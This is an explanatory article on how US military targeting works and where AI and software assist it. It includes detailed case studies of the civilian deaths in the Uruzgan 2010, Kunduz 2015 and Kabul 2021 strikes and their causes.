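# Civilians misidentified by AI and machine-assisted targeting: documented strikes and their causes

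## How a strike target is identified and where software enters

In military targeting, misidentification means attacking a person or object mistaken for a military target. Such mistakes long predate computers, but over the past quarter-century armed forces have come to find many of their targets with drones, sensors, databases and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Strikes that hit civilians in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh, Gaza, Ukraine and Iran have raised the question of what part these technologies played.

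Machine-assisted targeting is any targeting in which sensors, databases or software help to find, classify, rank or track a target, with or without AI. In several of the best-known cases, nobody has shown that AI was involved. Even where it was, the label explains little. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the term covers so many military systems that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. Judging a strike requires knowing which system was running, what it produced and what people did with the result.

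### From detection to attack

American procedure is the best documented. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US military's doctrine for choosing and attacking targets, describes a six-phase cycle. A commander sets objectives; analysts develop and rank possible targets; specialists match weapons to them and estimate the effects; the commander approves a list and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the attacks; and staff assess the results.

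Planned targets go through this cycle fairly slowly. Analysts open an electronic folder on a site, fill it with imagery and records, and choose the exact point to hit. A validation board then checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when force may be used. Before validation, intelligence agencies may vet the target by checking whether the folder describes the place correctly. The Joint Chiefs advise against requiring vetting for all targets because it would overwhelm the agencies. They reserve it for targets that the commander thinks are at high risk of being mischaracterised or may also serve civilians. This is a sensible way to ration experts, but it offers little protection when a folder is wrong and looks ordinary.

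Other targets turn up during operations, and forces may strike them within minutes. The sequence for these targets is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Suppose a drone crew sees a lorry leave a walled yard at dusk with long metal tubes on its bed. In the find step, the crew decides that the lorry deserves a closer look. In the fix step, the crew and analysts train sensors on it to establish what it is and exactly where. They are supposed to determine at this stage whether the tubes are rockets or well casings, and the tracking step already starts from a "positively identified target". If they lose the lorry while tracking it, they have to go back a step or two. In the target step, staff validate the target, check it for restrictions, estimate the harm to civilians, pick a weapon and obtain approval. Forces then attack and make a first assessment of the damage.

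The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general diligence in both kinds of targeting but accept that analysts may know less about a fleeting target at the time of the attack. When one aircraft carries both the camera and the missile, its crew can complete most of the sequence with much less outside coordination.

Planned strikes carry their own risk because the information behind them may be old. For a planned target, the last steps before the attack "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions". If the earlier decision rested on an old record, these steps will catch an error only if someone is willing to look again.

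### Who checks what

Positive identification is the first check, and the others depend on it. US forces commonly state the standard as reasonable certainty that the target is lawful. The doctrine instead defines the method, as an identification "derived from observation and analysis of target characteristics", such as visual recognition, electronic emissions or the coded signals that aircraft use to recognise friends. These techniques work well for warplanes and ships, which have recognisable shapes and transmissions, but rather badly for a man without a uniform. A crew can be certain that he has a shovel but wrong about whether he is burying a bomb.

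Analysts use prolonged surveillance to establish a "pattern of life", the routine of a person or place, such as who sleeps in a house, when children come out and which cars arrive at night. This supports the inference that someone is a fighter and shows when civilians are likely to be nearby. Both uses take time, and a target found ten minutes ago has not been watched long enough for either.

The no-strike list records places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools, embassies, places of worship, refugee camps and dams. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction they have since revised, the regional command (the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, for example) compiles the list and its commander approves it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains the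 records on schools, religious sites and medical facilities and checks entries for errors.

Each facility in the Modernized Integrated Database, the central store, has a numeric code for its function, such as 43410 for a hospital or 49610 for an ordinary school. Staff can draft a no-strike list by searching the database for protected codes, so a school still coded as a barracks will not appear in the results. Before an attack, staff must compare the target with the latest no-strike list. This check catches a site that is on both the target list and the no-strike list, but misses a protected site that is only on the target list.

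Entries can also come off the list. If fighters store weapons in a school, the school loses its protection. Analysts then add a second, "hostile" code, and the commander or a delegate can clear the school for attack. Troops do not have to wait for this paperwork if they are taking fire from the building, or if intelligence confirms its military use and the chance to strike is short. If the site shows no sign of returning to civilian use after twelve months, the command should have the protected entry removed, leaving only the military one, but analysts should keep the removed entry under review. A site can be listed for policy reasons alone, even when the law would allow an attack, a point made in the national reservations to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016).

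An analyst then estimates civilian harm by working through five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon or method spare them? If not, how many casualties should the commander expect? Would that number be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher command have to decide?

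For the second question the analyst draws a hazard area around the target. Its radius allows for the reach of the warhead and for a total error, calculated as

TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

CE90 is the radius around the aimpoint within which 90 percent of weapons should land. TLE90 is the radius within which the target's true position should lie 90 percent of the time. With a delivery error of 3 metres and a location error of 4 metres, the total error is 5 metres. If nothing protected lies inside the hazard area, the collateral damage estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the analyst moves through up to five levels, restricting the choice of weapon and fuse along the way. If necessary, the analyst finishes by estimating casualties from population density.

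Both terms under the root concern position, not whether the building there is a barracks or a clinic. The analyst must confirm that someone has made a positive identification, and stop if no one has, but is not responsible for making it. If the identification is wrong, the calculation is centred on the wrong building. The people inside count as the enemy, and only the neighbours count as civilians. In a footnote to the manual, which is largely about blast and fragments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". They cite operational feedback but give no figures, so the claim is weak statistical evidence.

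The estimate of civilian harm has gaps even when the target is right. It leaves out pedestrians and passing cars whose presence nobody could predict, as well as weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions. The imagery behind it should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. For a fleeting target, a forward observer, an air controller or the aircrew may make a quick estimate, usually by word of mouth. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode". In 2015, if the expected civilian toll exceeded a set cutoff, the decision went to a higher level. Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon dropped the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018. It quoted Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch as saying that without a cutoff, commanders lack a "forcing mechanism" for discussing how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon maintains that its estimates are rigorous.

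Military lawyers also review targets, and the commander who approves the strike is responsible for it. But *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of a 2026 strike on an Iranian school, points out that a lawyer who reads an outdated classification will probably approve the target. The process has many checks, but most share this weakness because they take the identification as their starting point.

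The assessment after a strike can repeat the same error. Its first stage establishes whether the weapon hit and what it damaged, so a direct hit on the wrong car looks like a success. Discovering the mistake usually takes a separate inquiry. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023) set out procedures for reducing and responding to civilian harm. It was part of a programme that began in 2022 and also called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. By August 2026 a partial restoration looked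 possible, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

### Four places where machines help

The first is object detection. A computer-vision model marks the regions of an image or video frame that resemble things in its training data, and gives each a label and usually a confidence score. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, applies this to drone and satellite imagery. The label describes only how an object looks, so "truck" may be correct for the lorry with the tubes without indicating whose truck it is or what it carries.

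Software can also score people by how closely their data, such as phone contacts, movements and group memberships, resembles that of known fighters. Someone must choose the score above which a person becomes a suspect, and a high score is only an inference that the person might be a fighter. Face recognition, by contrast, tries to establish who a person is. Even a perfect match would not show that the person fights for anyone. Wood and colleagues describe a face recognition tool from the company Clearview AI, which offered its services to Ukraine and claims to have a collection of 10 billion images. How reliable the tool is remains unclear.

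A third kind of software, the decision-support system, combines and analyses records, then recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. These systems date from the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand, so a recommendation from a computer is not in itself evidence of AI. Newer ones use machine learning. MetaConstellation, from the company Palantir, draws on satellites, radar, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking signals and social media. By Palantir's account, it alerts users when conditions they have set are met and answers questions in plain English. Combining sources can expose a mistake if a fresh image contradicts an old record, but it can also hide one, because the person at the screen sees a single entry and not the ageing file behind it. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, worry most that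 faster recommendations leave people less time to question them, when people already tend to trust a machine's output (automation bias).

Last, a weapon can select its own target. Some loitering munitions, expendable armed drones that circle an area and then dive, carry software meant to recognise a target and attack it. Wood and colleagues distinguish weapons that do this only in the final stage of an attack, or after losing their link to the operator, from those that carry out the whole attack themselves. In the other three roles, a person can still reject the machine's output before the strike. Here, people make their decisions earlier, when they choose where and when to launch and what the weapon should look for, so they have not assessed a civilian vehicle that drives into the area later.

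### Misidentification, other harm and the law

A civilian killed in an air strike was misidentified only if the attackers mistook that person for a lawful target. This happens, for example, when they fire on a well-digger's lorry because they take him for a rocket crew. If the lorry does carry rockets and the blast kills a family in the next house, the attackers identified their target correctly, and whether they should have fired depends on what harm they expected and what they stood to gain. If the missile veers off and hits a bakery, the weapon or its guidance failed. If the attackers know the lorry belongs to a well-digger and fire anyway, they are deliberately attacking a civilian. The Pentagon's definition of collateral damage covers any unintentional or incidental injury to people who are not lawful targets, so it includes both the well-digger killed by mistake and the family next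 door. Official totals of collateral damage therefore do not show how often forces attacked the wrong target.

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security treats this duty as binding customary law. What is feasible depends on the time and means available, so a crew under fire is required to check less than a planner with months to spare. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt about whether a school, a house or another normally civilian object serves a military purpose, the attacker must presume that it does not. Article 50 contains a similar rule for people.

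The treaty gives no percentage for how much doubt is too much. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observed in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that abstract discussion tends to picture a threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough". An attacker who makes an honest mistake can still have breached the duty to verify by skipping a feasible check, but the war crime of attacking civilian objects requires intent.

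### Grading the evidence of AI involvement

Claims that AI caused a particular strike range from well documented to pure guesswork. A scale of four levels keeps them apart.

1. No AI known. The public record shows people working with cameras, radios, databases or maps. Secret use remains possible, but nobody has produced evidence of it.
2. AI used in the campaign. Officials or credible reporting place an AI system in the wider operation, and nothing public ties its output to the strike in question.
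3. AI shown to have cued or recommended this target. Records or informed witnesses connect a system's output to the particular person, vehicle or building, and people then decided to attack.
4. Weapon reported to have chosen the target itself. Investigators, officials or a manufacturer attribute the final selection to the weapon's software.

A higher level means more machine involvement, but not necessarily firmer proof. Level 4 is labelled "reported" because wreckage and sales brochures can establish what a drone was able to do, but there may be no public record of which mode its operator chose during the strike.

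## Uruzgan 2010 and Kunduz 2015, two errors by crews relying on sensors

Two American strikes in Afghanistan show that people with powerful cameras and time to use them can still attack civilians. Nobody has produced evidence that AI took part in either strike, so both are at the first level of the scale. In Uruzgan in 2010, the crew of a Predator drone misidentified the people in three vehicles, and helicopters then attacked them. In Kunduz in 2015, the crew aboard an aircraft fired on a hospital.

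### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, more than 30 people from mountain villages in central Afghanistan set out in two SUVs and a pickup truck. According to *Anatomy of a tragic error*, The Week's reprint of a 2011 reconstruction by David Cloud of the Los Angeles Times, they included shopkeepers going to Kabul for supplies, students returning to school, people who needed medical treatment and families visiting relatives. Their route to the main road ran through Uruzgan province. Hours earlier, helicopters had dropped a dozen US special operations soldiers there, near the village of Khod, to look for insurgents.

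The Army captain in charge at Khod had to decide whether the vehicles were a threat, but he couldn't see them. Video analysts in Florida watched the Predator's footage and typed what they saw into a chat room. An intelligence coordinator at an air base in Nevada read these messages to the drone's pilot and camera operator. The pilot radioed the captain's air controller, the soldier who directs aircraft from the ground. The analysts had no direct line to the controller and couldn't hear what the pilot told him.

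A gunship crew had spotted the vehicles first. At 05:08 they saw two of the drivers flash their headlights, and six minutes later the captain's team told them that he intended to destroy the vehicles and the people in them. He still needed positive identification, so for more than three hours people looked for evidence to support a strike he already had in mind, which can easily lead to confirmation bias.

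*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory in Geographical Imaginations, traces the analysts' messages using the Army's case file and the Predator crew's recorded conversation. At 05:36 the analysts reported at least one child near an SUV. The camera operator swore and doubted that anyone would have "kids out at this hour". The pilot asked why the analysts hadn't written "possible" child, and why they were so quick to report children but not a rifle. At 05:38 the analysts reported two children. The pilot then told the air controller about a possible rifle and "two possible children", as if the two sightings were equally doubtful.

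He later told the Army's investigators that the crew would call something "possible" when they were unsure of what an analyst had reported. An intelligence sergeant who had followed the chat maintained that all such reports before the strike were only "possible". But none of the earlier messages about children that he read into the record contained the word.

At 05:40 the analysts in Florida saw a man help a child into the back of an SUV. At about the same time the crew thought they saw a scuffle in the back of the pickup. The pilot reported the "potential use of human shields" without consulting the analysts. It is impossible to tell whether he was reinterpreting their message or describing something else.

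The children came up again at about 07:38, when the pilot passed on a count of 21 "military-age males", no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed they were about twelve, again without asking the analysts, and the pilot said early teens. The analysts agreed, then reduced their count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, although nobody had reported seeing the adolescent with one.

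The analysts were also wrong, counting no women in a group that, by Cloud's account, included several women and as many as four children under six. The images were fuzzy, as drone video often is. If the crew had relayed every message accurately, the captain would have received a stronger warning but still a poor description of who was in the vehicles.

The crew also interpreted ordinary behaviour as hostile. When the travellers stopped to pray at dawn, the camera operator took it as a sign that they were Taliban, and the coordinator predicted that they would soon do something "nefarious". The crew took a warm spot in the back of a truck to be "all their guns". When passengers got out with no rifles showing, the crew supposed that they had left them inside, and so did not treat the lack of visible weapons as evidence that they were civilians.

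Shortly before 07:00, two F-15 jets flew overhead and the convoy turned west, away from its earlier course towards Khod. The analysts wrote that it seemed to be leaving the area, and then that it was too far from US troops to be flanking them. The coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell. The pilot never passed the analysts' view to the controller, and later defended this as the most conservative choice because it kept the soldiers safe. An officer on the investigating team objected that to him "conservative" meant holding fire, which fits better with the legal presumption of civilian status. When investigators asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to avoid the attack, he said it could have travelled north.

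The captain had reasons to be afraid. US personnel were intercepting calls that suggested Taliban fighters were gathering nearby, and he had reports from his outposts that women and children were leaving their villages, which he took as a sign of a coming attack. But nobody could show that the voices belonged to anyone in the convoy. At 07:40 his team announced that he had positive identification, based on weapons, the make-up of the group and the intercepts, although by Cloud's account nobody had clearly identified a weapon.

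His request for air support also changed along the way. He had asked for helicopters as a precaution, under an unofficial label that special forces used when they expected a fight. By the time the request reached the helicopter crews, it described soldiers already in contact with the enemy. The crews took off believing that people they knew needed rescuing from trucks with heavy weapons, though nobody had seen any heavy weapons.

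The strike could still have been stopped soon after 08:00, when Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar, watched the drone video and advised against it. He saw no hostile act or intent, and he reasoned that any child analysts could make out in such poor footage must be fairly young. Officers at the headquarters decided to send Apache helicopters to halt the vehicles and search them. Meanwhile, Colonel Gus Benton, a more senior commander at Bagram who had not consulted a map, was pressing for an attack because he thought the convoy was still approaching Khod.

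The captain at Khod did not know about the plan to stop and search the vehicles. He said he told Kandahar between 08:20 and 08:30 that he was about to attack. Investigators couldn't verify this because their transcripts of his reports ended at 06:50. An operations officer in Kandahar insisted his team would have stopped the strike if the captain had told them about it.

A little before 09:00, missiles from two Kiowa helicopters hit the first and third vehicles. One of the Army's investigators put the convoy about 15 kilometres from Khod by then, compared with 5.5 when aircraft first found it; Cloud gives the final distance as 12 miles (about 19 kilometres). The crews stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing and suspected that women were present, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. The rules required civilian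 casualties to be reported up the chain of command, but this took about 12 hours.

The US counted 15 or 16 men killed and 12 people wounded, including a woman and three children. Village elders told Cloud that 23 people had died, including two boys aged three and four. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), a public statement by U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, gave the toll as "up to 23", which leaves the difference unresolved.

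### The hospital in Kunduz

Taliban fighters captured the northern city of Kunduz on 28 September 2015. US special forces and Afghan troops fought their way back in and held the police headquarters, where they got little rest for days. On the night of 2 October, an Afghan unit planned to clear a compound belonging to Afghanistan's intelligence agency, the National Directorate of Security. The unit said the Taliban held the compound. It was 506 metres from the police headquarters, out of the Americans' sight. A trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) stood about 400 metres beyond it.

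The Americans had support from an AC-130U, a large gunship with television and infrared cameras. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) reconstructs the crew's mistake from cockpit recordings and sensor video. The ground team's air controller read out the correct coordinates of the security compound, and the crew entered them. But the crew had earlier moved away from the city to avoid a threat from the ground, and the sensors were less accurate from there. The camera pointed at an open field 329 metres west of the compound.

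The camera operator looked for something more like the target. He found what he called "the only large complex in the area", about 300 metres south-west of the field. This was the hospital. The fire control officer then changed the target location in the aircraft's system to match it.

The navigator asked whether the large complex was the right place. The air controller asked the ground commander, who asked the Afghans, and a yes came back in about 15 seconds. But nobody on the ground could see the aircraft's picture, and the crew didn't read out the coordinates of the building they had found. The Afghans could confirm only that their target was a large compound.

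The crew then reported nine men walking around the hospital grounds. The controller replied that the Taliban held the compound and that the nine were therefore hostile. His information was about the security compound, but the crew applied it to the men they saw at the hospital.

They soon had a chance to correct the error, when the aircraft moved to an orbit directly over the city, where its sensors were more accurate. The camera operator tried the original coordinates again, and this time they led to the security compound, which he thought looked like a county prison. He told the others that he wanted to be completely sure before they started declaring people hostile. The navigator said "Copy", and the pilot did not respond. The navigator then told the ground team that their coordinates had led to an open field, which was true of the earlier attempt but not the latest one.

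From then on, the crew relied on a verbal description of an outer wall, several buildings and an arch-shaped gate. It had passed from an Afghan officer through an interpreter to the ground commander, then through the controller to the aircraft. The investigators noted that this description would fit a typical Afghan urban area. The crew asked which side the gate was on, and the controller said north. The hospital had a vehicle gate with a covered overhang on its north side, while the security compound's only vehicle gate was on the south. After discussing whether an overhang could count as an arch, the crew decided that the hospital was the better match, and one of them later wrote that they had known this with "100% certainty".

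Before firing, the navigator asked the controller to confirm that he wanted the large T-shaped building in the centre of the compound. The controller said yes, although he had never seen the target. The investigators criticised the controller for using vague phrases such as "soften the target" and the navigator for asking leading questions. It would have been safer for the navigator to ask the controller what shape the building was before describing it.

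The crew had watched the hospital area for 68 minutes, apart from a few minutes on the other compound, and had seen no hostile act. The ground commander said he approved the strike because he believed the Afghan assault convoy was under fire near its target. The convoy was about nine kilometres away, at the north end of the airfield, and the aircraft's crew could see it there. The investigators rejected his account as implausible and concluded that he had wanted fire support before the assault, which he had no authority to order. The strike would have broken the rules of engagement even if the crew had aimed at the right compound.

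### Why neither the list nor the phone calls stopped the attack

The hospital had been on the US no-strike list since October 2014. MSF also sent the hospital's coordinates to several headquarters as the fighting spread, and at least 35 people received them by email before the attack. But the procedure for approving the ground operation didn't require anyone to check the list, and the operation's planners hadn't checked it.

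The gunship's crew took off 69 minutes early to help troops in combat and missed their usual briefing. Their headquarters emailed them the hospital's location at 18:47, but the aircraft's data link failed at 21:09, before the message got through. The email reached the crew's computer on 4 October, the day after the strike. Nobody at headquarters checked that it had arrived, and the crew didn't radio to ask for the missing information.

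Headquarters could still have caught the error at 02:07, a minute before firing, when the crew radioed the coordinates of the building they were about to hit. But the crew used the wrong radio procedure, and headquarters staff neither acknowledged the message nor plotted the position on a map. The hospital was also hard to identify in the dark. It had two MSF flags on its roof but no red cross or red crescent, and at least one crew member had observed it on an earlier mission without realising that it was a hospital.

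The first rounds landed at 02:08. At 02:19 an MSF representative phoned an officer at a special operations headquarters to say that aircraft were attacking the hospital. The staff there thought the gunship was firing at armed people north of the hospital, so they radioed the crew to ask whether any fire had affected the trauma centre "to the south". The crew's answer, that all the effects were in and around the T-shaped building, sounded reassuring even though that building was the trauma centre.

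The investigators found that headquarters recognised the mistake at 02:25, but in their narrative an officer told the operations centre about it at 02:33. The staff had been speaking to the aircraft but never ordered it to cease fire. Instead, an officer phoned the ground commander, and the controller radioed the crew at 02:38. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* credits the ground commander with halting the strike at about that time, but by the investigators' timeline the crew had fired their last round at the hospital a minute earlier.

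They had fired 211 rounds in half an hour and destroyed the main building. MSF had 105 patients in the hospital that night. The US investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later put the death toll at 42, including 14 of its staff, a figure that Central Command said nobody had independently verified.

### A misread image and an overruled coordinate

The Uruzgan crew had the right vehicles in view but misjudged the people in them, whereas the Kunduz crew rejected correct coordinates. It was reasonable for the Kunduz crew to look elsewhere at first, because the sensor showed an empty field instead of a walled compound, and sensors can point to the wrong spot. Their serious mistake was keeping the substitute building as the target after a second, more accurate reading had found the real one.

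The two errors need different remedies. If the gunship's crew had been required to read out the coordinates of the building in their sights, someone might have noticed that they didn't match the target's. The same rule would not have helped in Uruzgan, where everyone knew which vehicles they meant. A sharper picture or a direct line between the analysts and the captain would have been more useful there.

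Yet in both cases someone had raised a valid doubt before the attack. The Florida analysts thought the convoy was leaving, and the gunship's camera operator had found the real target. The officers who approved the strikes received neither message and could not see the targets themselves. Both justified the attacks as defence against a threat to friendly forces, who were many kilometres from the targets.

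### Findings, punishments and objections

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's inquiry into Uruzgan, found that the Predator crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was harmless. He also blamed poorly functioning command posts for failing to give the captain the evidence and analysis that would have shown the convoy was harmless. *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident on Feb. 21, 2010* (2010) also described failures on the ground and in the air. That account is fairer than the headlines that blamed the drone crew alone, given what officers in Kandahar and Bagram knew or could have checked.

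General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and formally admonished two of lower rank. He also asked the Air Force to investigate the Predator crew. Nobody faced a court-martial. American officers apologised in the villages and paid about $2,900 to each survivor and $4,800 to the families of the dead. McHale recommended that the military stop using the term "military-age male" because it had come to imply hostility, and McChrystal agreed.

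After Kunduz, investigators identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. Commanders removed one officer from command, sent five people out of Afghanistan, issued reprimands, and ordered counselling and retraining. They handled all the cases administratively, saying that the errors were unintentional and that equipment had failed. Within weeks of the attack, the headquarters in Kabul also added the no-strike list to its procedure for approving operations.

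MSF did not accept that the attack was simply a chain of mistakes. Common Dreams (2015) reported MSF's complaint that "human error" didn't fit the known facts and that the official account left "more questions than answers". MSF (2015) had based its internal review on staff interviews, satellite images, emails and phone records, and estimated that the attack lasted about an hour, roughly twice as long as the American figure. Its general director, Christopher Stokes, said that from inside the hospital the attack seemed to have "a purpose to kill and destroy". He added that MSF didn't know why and had no view from the cockpit.

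Some of the patients were wounded Taliban fighters, which added to suspicions that the attack was deliberate. US intelligence believed that insurgents visited the hospital, but the investigators found no specific reports that they used it as a base, and concluded that the crew knew none of this. In the recordings, the crew look for the security compound, doubt that they have found it and finally persuade themselves that they have, which supports the finding of mistaken identity. The recordings do not excuse the decision to fire, or answer MSF's question about who should have called off a gunship that was flying over a crowded city with failed communications.

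Whether the Kunduz strike was a war crime is harder to settle. Investigators found that the ground commander "willfully" broke the rules of engagement and that neither he nor the aircraft's commander had properly distinguished fighters from civilians. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, accepted that some of those involved had violated the law of armed conflict. He did not conclude that these failures amounted to a war crime, a label that Central Command said was typically reserved for intentional acts. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) noted that this is contrary to some interpretations of international law. The disagreement is over whether recklessness can be enough or an attacker must intend to hit civilians or a protected building. MSF wanted an independent inquiry, but the United States left the investigation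 and the punishments to its own military.

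## The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, two days before the last American troops were due to leave Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla parked in a Kabul courtyard. The missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old engineer with an American aid group, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. The military believed the car held explosives for an attack on the city's airport, but Ahmadi had just come home from work with containers of water.

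Poor images and garbled messages help to explain the errors in Uruzgan and Kunduz, but in Kabul the Americans had eight hours to observe their target in daylight with several drones.

### Why they were looking for a white Corolla

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at an airport gate. The most detailed timeline of what followed is in *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), a US Central Command (CENTCOM) transcript of a briefing that McKenzie, its commander, gave on 17 September.

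In the 36 hours before the strike, officers at the airport and in the strike cell, the team running the drone operation from Qatar, received more than 60 reports of imminent attacks. Most came from intercepted signals and some from informants. They didn't all agree, but a white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly as the car the attackers would use. Other intelligence pointed to a compound where ISIS-K planners were supposedly at work, and by the morning of 29 August as many as six Reaper drones were watching it.

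The tip about the car narrowed the search very little. According to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*, the Corolla is considered the most common vehicle on Afghan roads. Ahmadi's car stood out because it stopped at the compound, so the case against him depended heavily on the analysts being right about what the compound was.

McKenzie insisted that the compound was an ISIS-K site, and pointed out that militants fired rockets at the airport from there less than a day later. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who later reviewed the strike, was less sure. He did not dispute the intelligence itself, but thought the mistake was probably in the "correlation of that intelligence to a specific house", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*.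 The rocket fire does not settle whether McKenzie was right, because later in the same briefing he said the rockets came from "near" the compound, and even a real launch site would not implicate everyone who stopped there.

### From the first stop to the last

Ahmadi's car reached the compound at 08:52. Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him. The people watching noticed that it resembled the computer bag the airport bomber had carried. They assumed it held explosives too, according to Kaufman and Liebermann's CNN report, *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*. The bag held a computer that Ahmadi had stopped to pick up for a co-worker on the way to the office, Schmitt and Mazzetti (2021) found in the New York Times.

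At 09:05 he collected another man with a bag, and at 09:35 all three went into a building in a second compound. It was the office of Ahmadi's employer, Nutrition and Education International (NEI), a California-based group that fights malnutrition. McKenzie said "we now know" this, which implies the strike cell did not know it that morning.

The men unloaded bags and jugs from the car at 11:19 and drove off three minutes later. At about the same time, US forces received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. The intelligence may well have been true of someone, but the analysts were closely watching one car, and the unloading they had just seen fit the description.

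After a long stop at another office building, the car returned to NEI at 14:00. Men then loaded its boot with heavy objects that the analysts judged to be explosives. According to Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian casualties, an official later told CENTCOM's investigators that the driver had loaded the car "carefully" and "gingerly", and that this had contributed to the decision to strike. Security-camera footage obtained by the New York Times showed Ahmadi and a colleague with canisters of water. Full canisters are heavy, and people tend to lift them carefully whatever is inside. VOA's *US Afghan Airstrike May Have Mistaken Aid Worker for IS Fighter* explains that water was scarce after the Afghan government collapsed. Schmitt and Mazzetti reported that Ahmadi was taking the water home to his family.

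The car left at 15:47 with four men in it. At 16:11 Ahmadi dropped one off at the place where he had picked up a passenger that morning. He let another out several hundred metres north of the suspected ISIS-K compound, and the last at 16:39. Ahmadi was giving colleagues a lift home after a day of errands, but analysts who suspected a plot saw a car touring the city and passing close to the compound again.

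At 16:51 Ahmadi backed the car into the courtyard of his family's home, about three kilometres from the airport. When a man walked up to the car, the analysts took him for an accomplice. This was the closest the car had been to the airport all day, and McKenzie said the team feared that it could reach the boundary in moments. The car's short distance from the airport helped persuade the strike cell to fire.

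An office worker is about as likely as a bomber to collect a bag, load containers and drop off passengers. Eight hours of watching this should therefore have left the analysts roughly as unsure as they were at 08:52, but they became more certain. The political scientist Micah Zenko told The Intercept that everyone was "primed to look for another car bomb", and that combining this with too little time leads to mental shortcuts.

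### The children in the courtyard

McKenzie said the strike cell fired when it did because the car was stationary, which was supposed to reduce the risk to civilians. The crew also set the Hellfire missile, which hit at 16:53, to explode inside the vehicle. Both precautions make sense if the only people nearby are the targets, and the cell reported only two adult men, one in the car and one beside it.

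In the footage, Said found evidence of a child at the compound about two minutes before the launch. He was emphatic that the strike cell had missed it, and Kaufman and Liebermann report that he checked this against the team's chat messages, recorded communications and sworn testimony. He also argued that the child was easy to miss, telling reporters, "You have to be like, no kidding, looking for it" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Denial of Wrongdoing in Deadly Kabul Strike Reveals 'Systemic Problem' at Pentagon*).

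The missile took about half a minute to arrive after launch, and in that time three more children approached the car, a senior military official told The Washington Post (*Analysis suggests no evidence of explosives in target of U.S. drone strike*, 2021). They came too late to affect the decision to fire, but the first child had appeared early enough to affect it.

CENTCOM's investigators noted that trees and an overhang limited the view of the courtyard. This partly excuses the analysts for missing a child, but it also gave them weak grounds for thinking the courtyard was clear, since anyone under the overhang would have been hidden. The teams operating the drones could add context only through a secure chat, which had some of the same weaknesses as the arrangement in Uruzgan. CNN had also reported that the CIA warned of civilians in the area, but the Pentagon's public summary of Said's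 review does not mention such a warning.

The missile killed Ahmadi, three of his children (Zamir, 20; Faisal, 16; and Farzad, 10) and his cousin Naser, 30. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) listed the other five victims as Arwin, 7; Benyamin, 6; Malika and Somaya, both 3; and Hayat, 2.

### How journalists overturned the official account

That day the military announced that it had stopped an attack. In CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command statement on defensive strike in Kabul* (2021), a spokesman reported "significant secondary explosions" from the car, which he took as a sign of "a substantial amount of explosive material". He added that there were no indications of civilian casualties. The secondary explosions came too late to influence the decision to fire, but they reassured the people who had made it. A service member told investigators that the explosions were "massive".

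Later the same day, CENTCOM issued a revised statement that acknowledged reports of civilian deaths but repeated the claim about explosives (Just Security, *We Drafted Questions to Investigate U.S. August 29 Drone Strike in Kabul*). On 1 September, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, conceded that others might have died but called the attack a "righteous strike".

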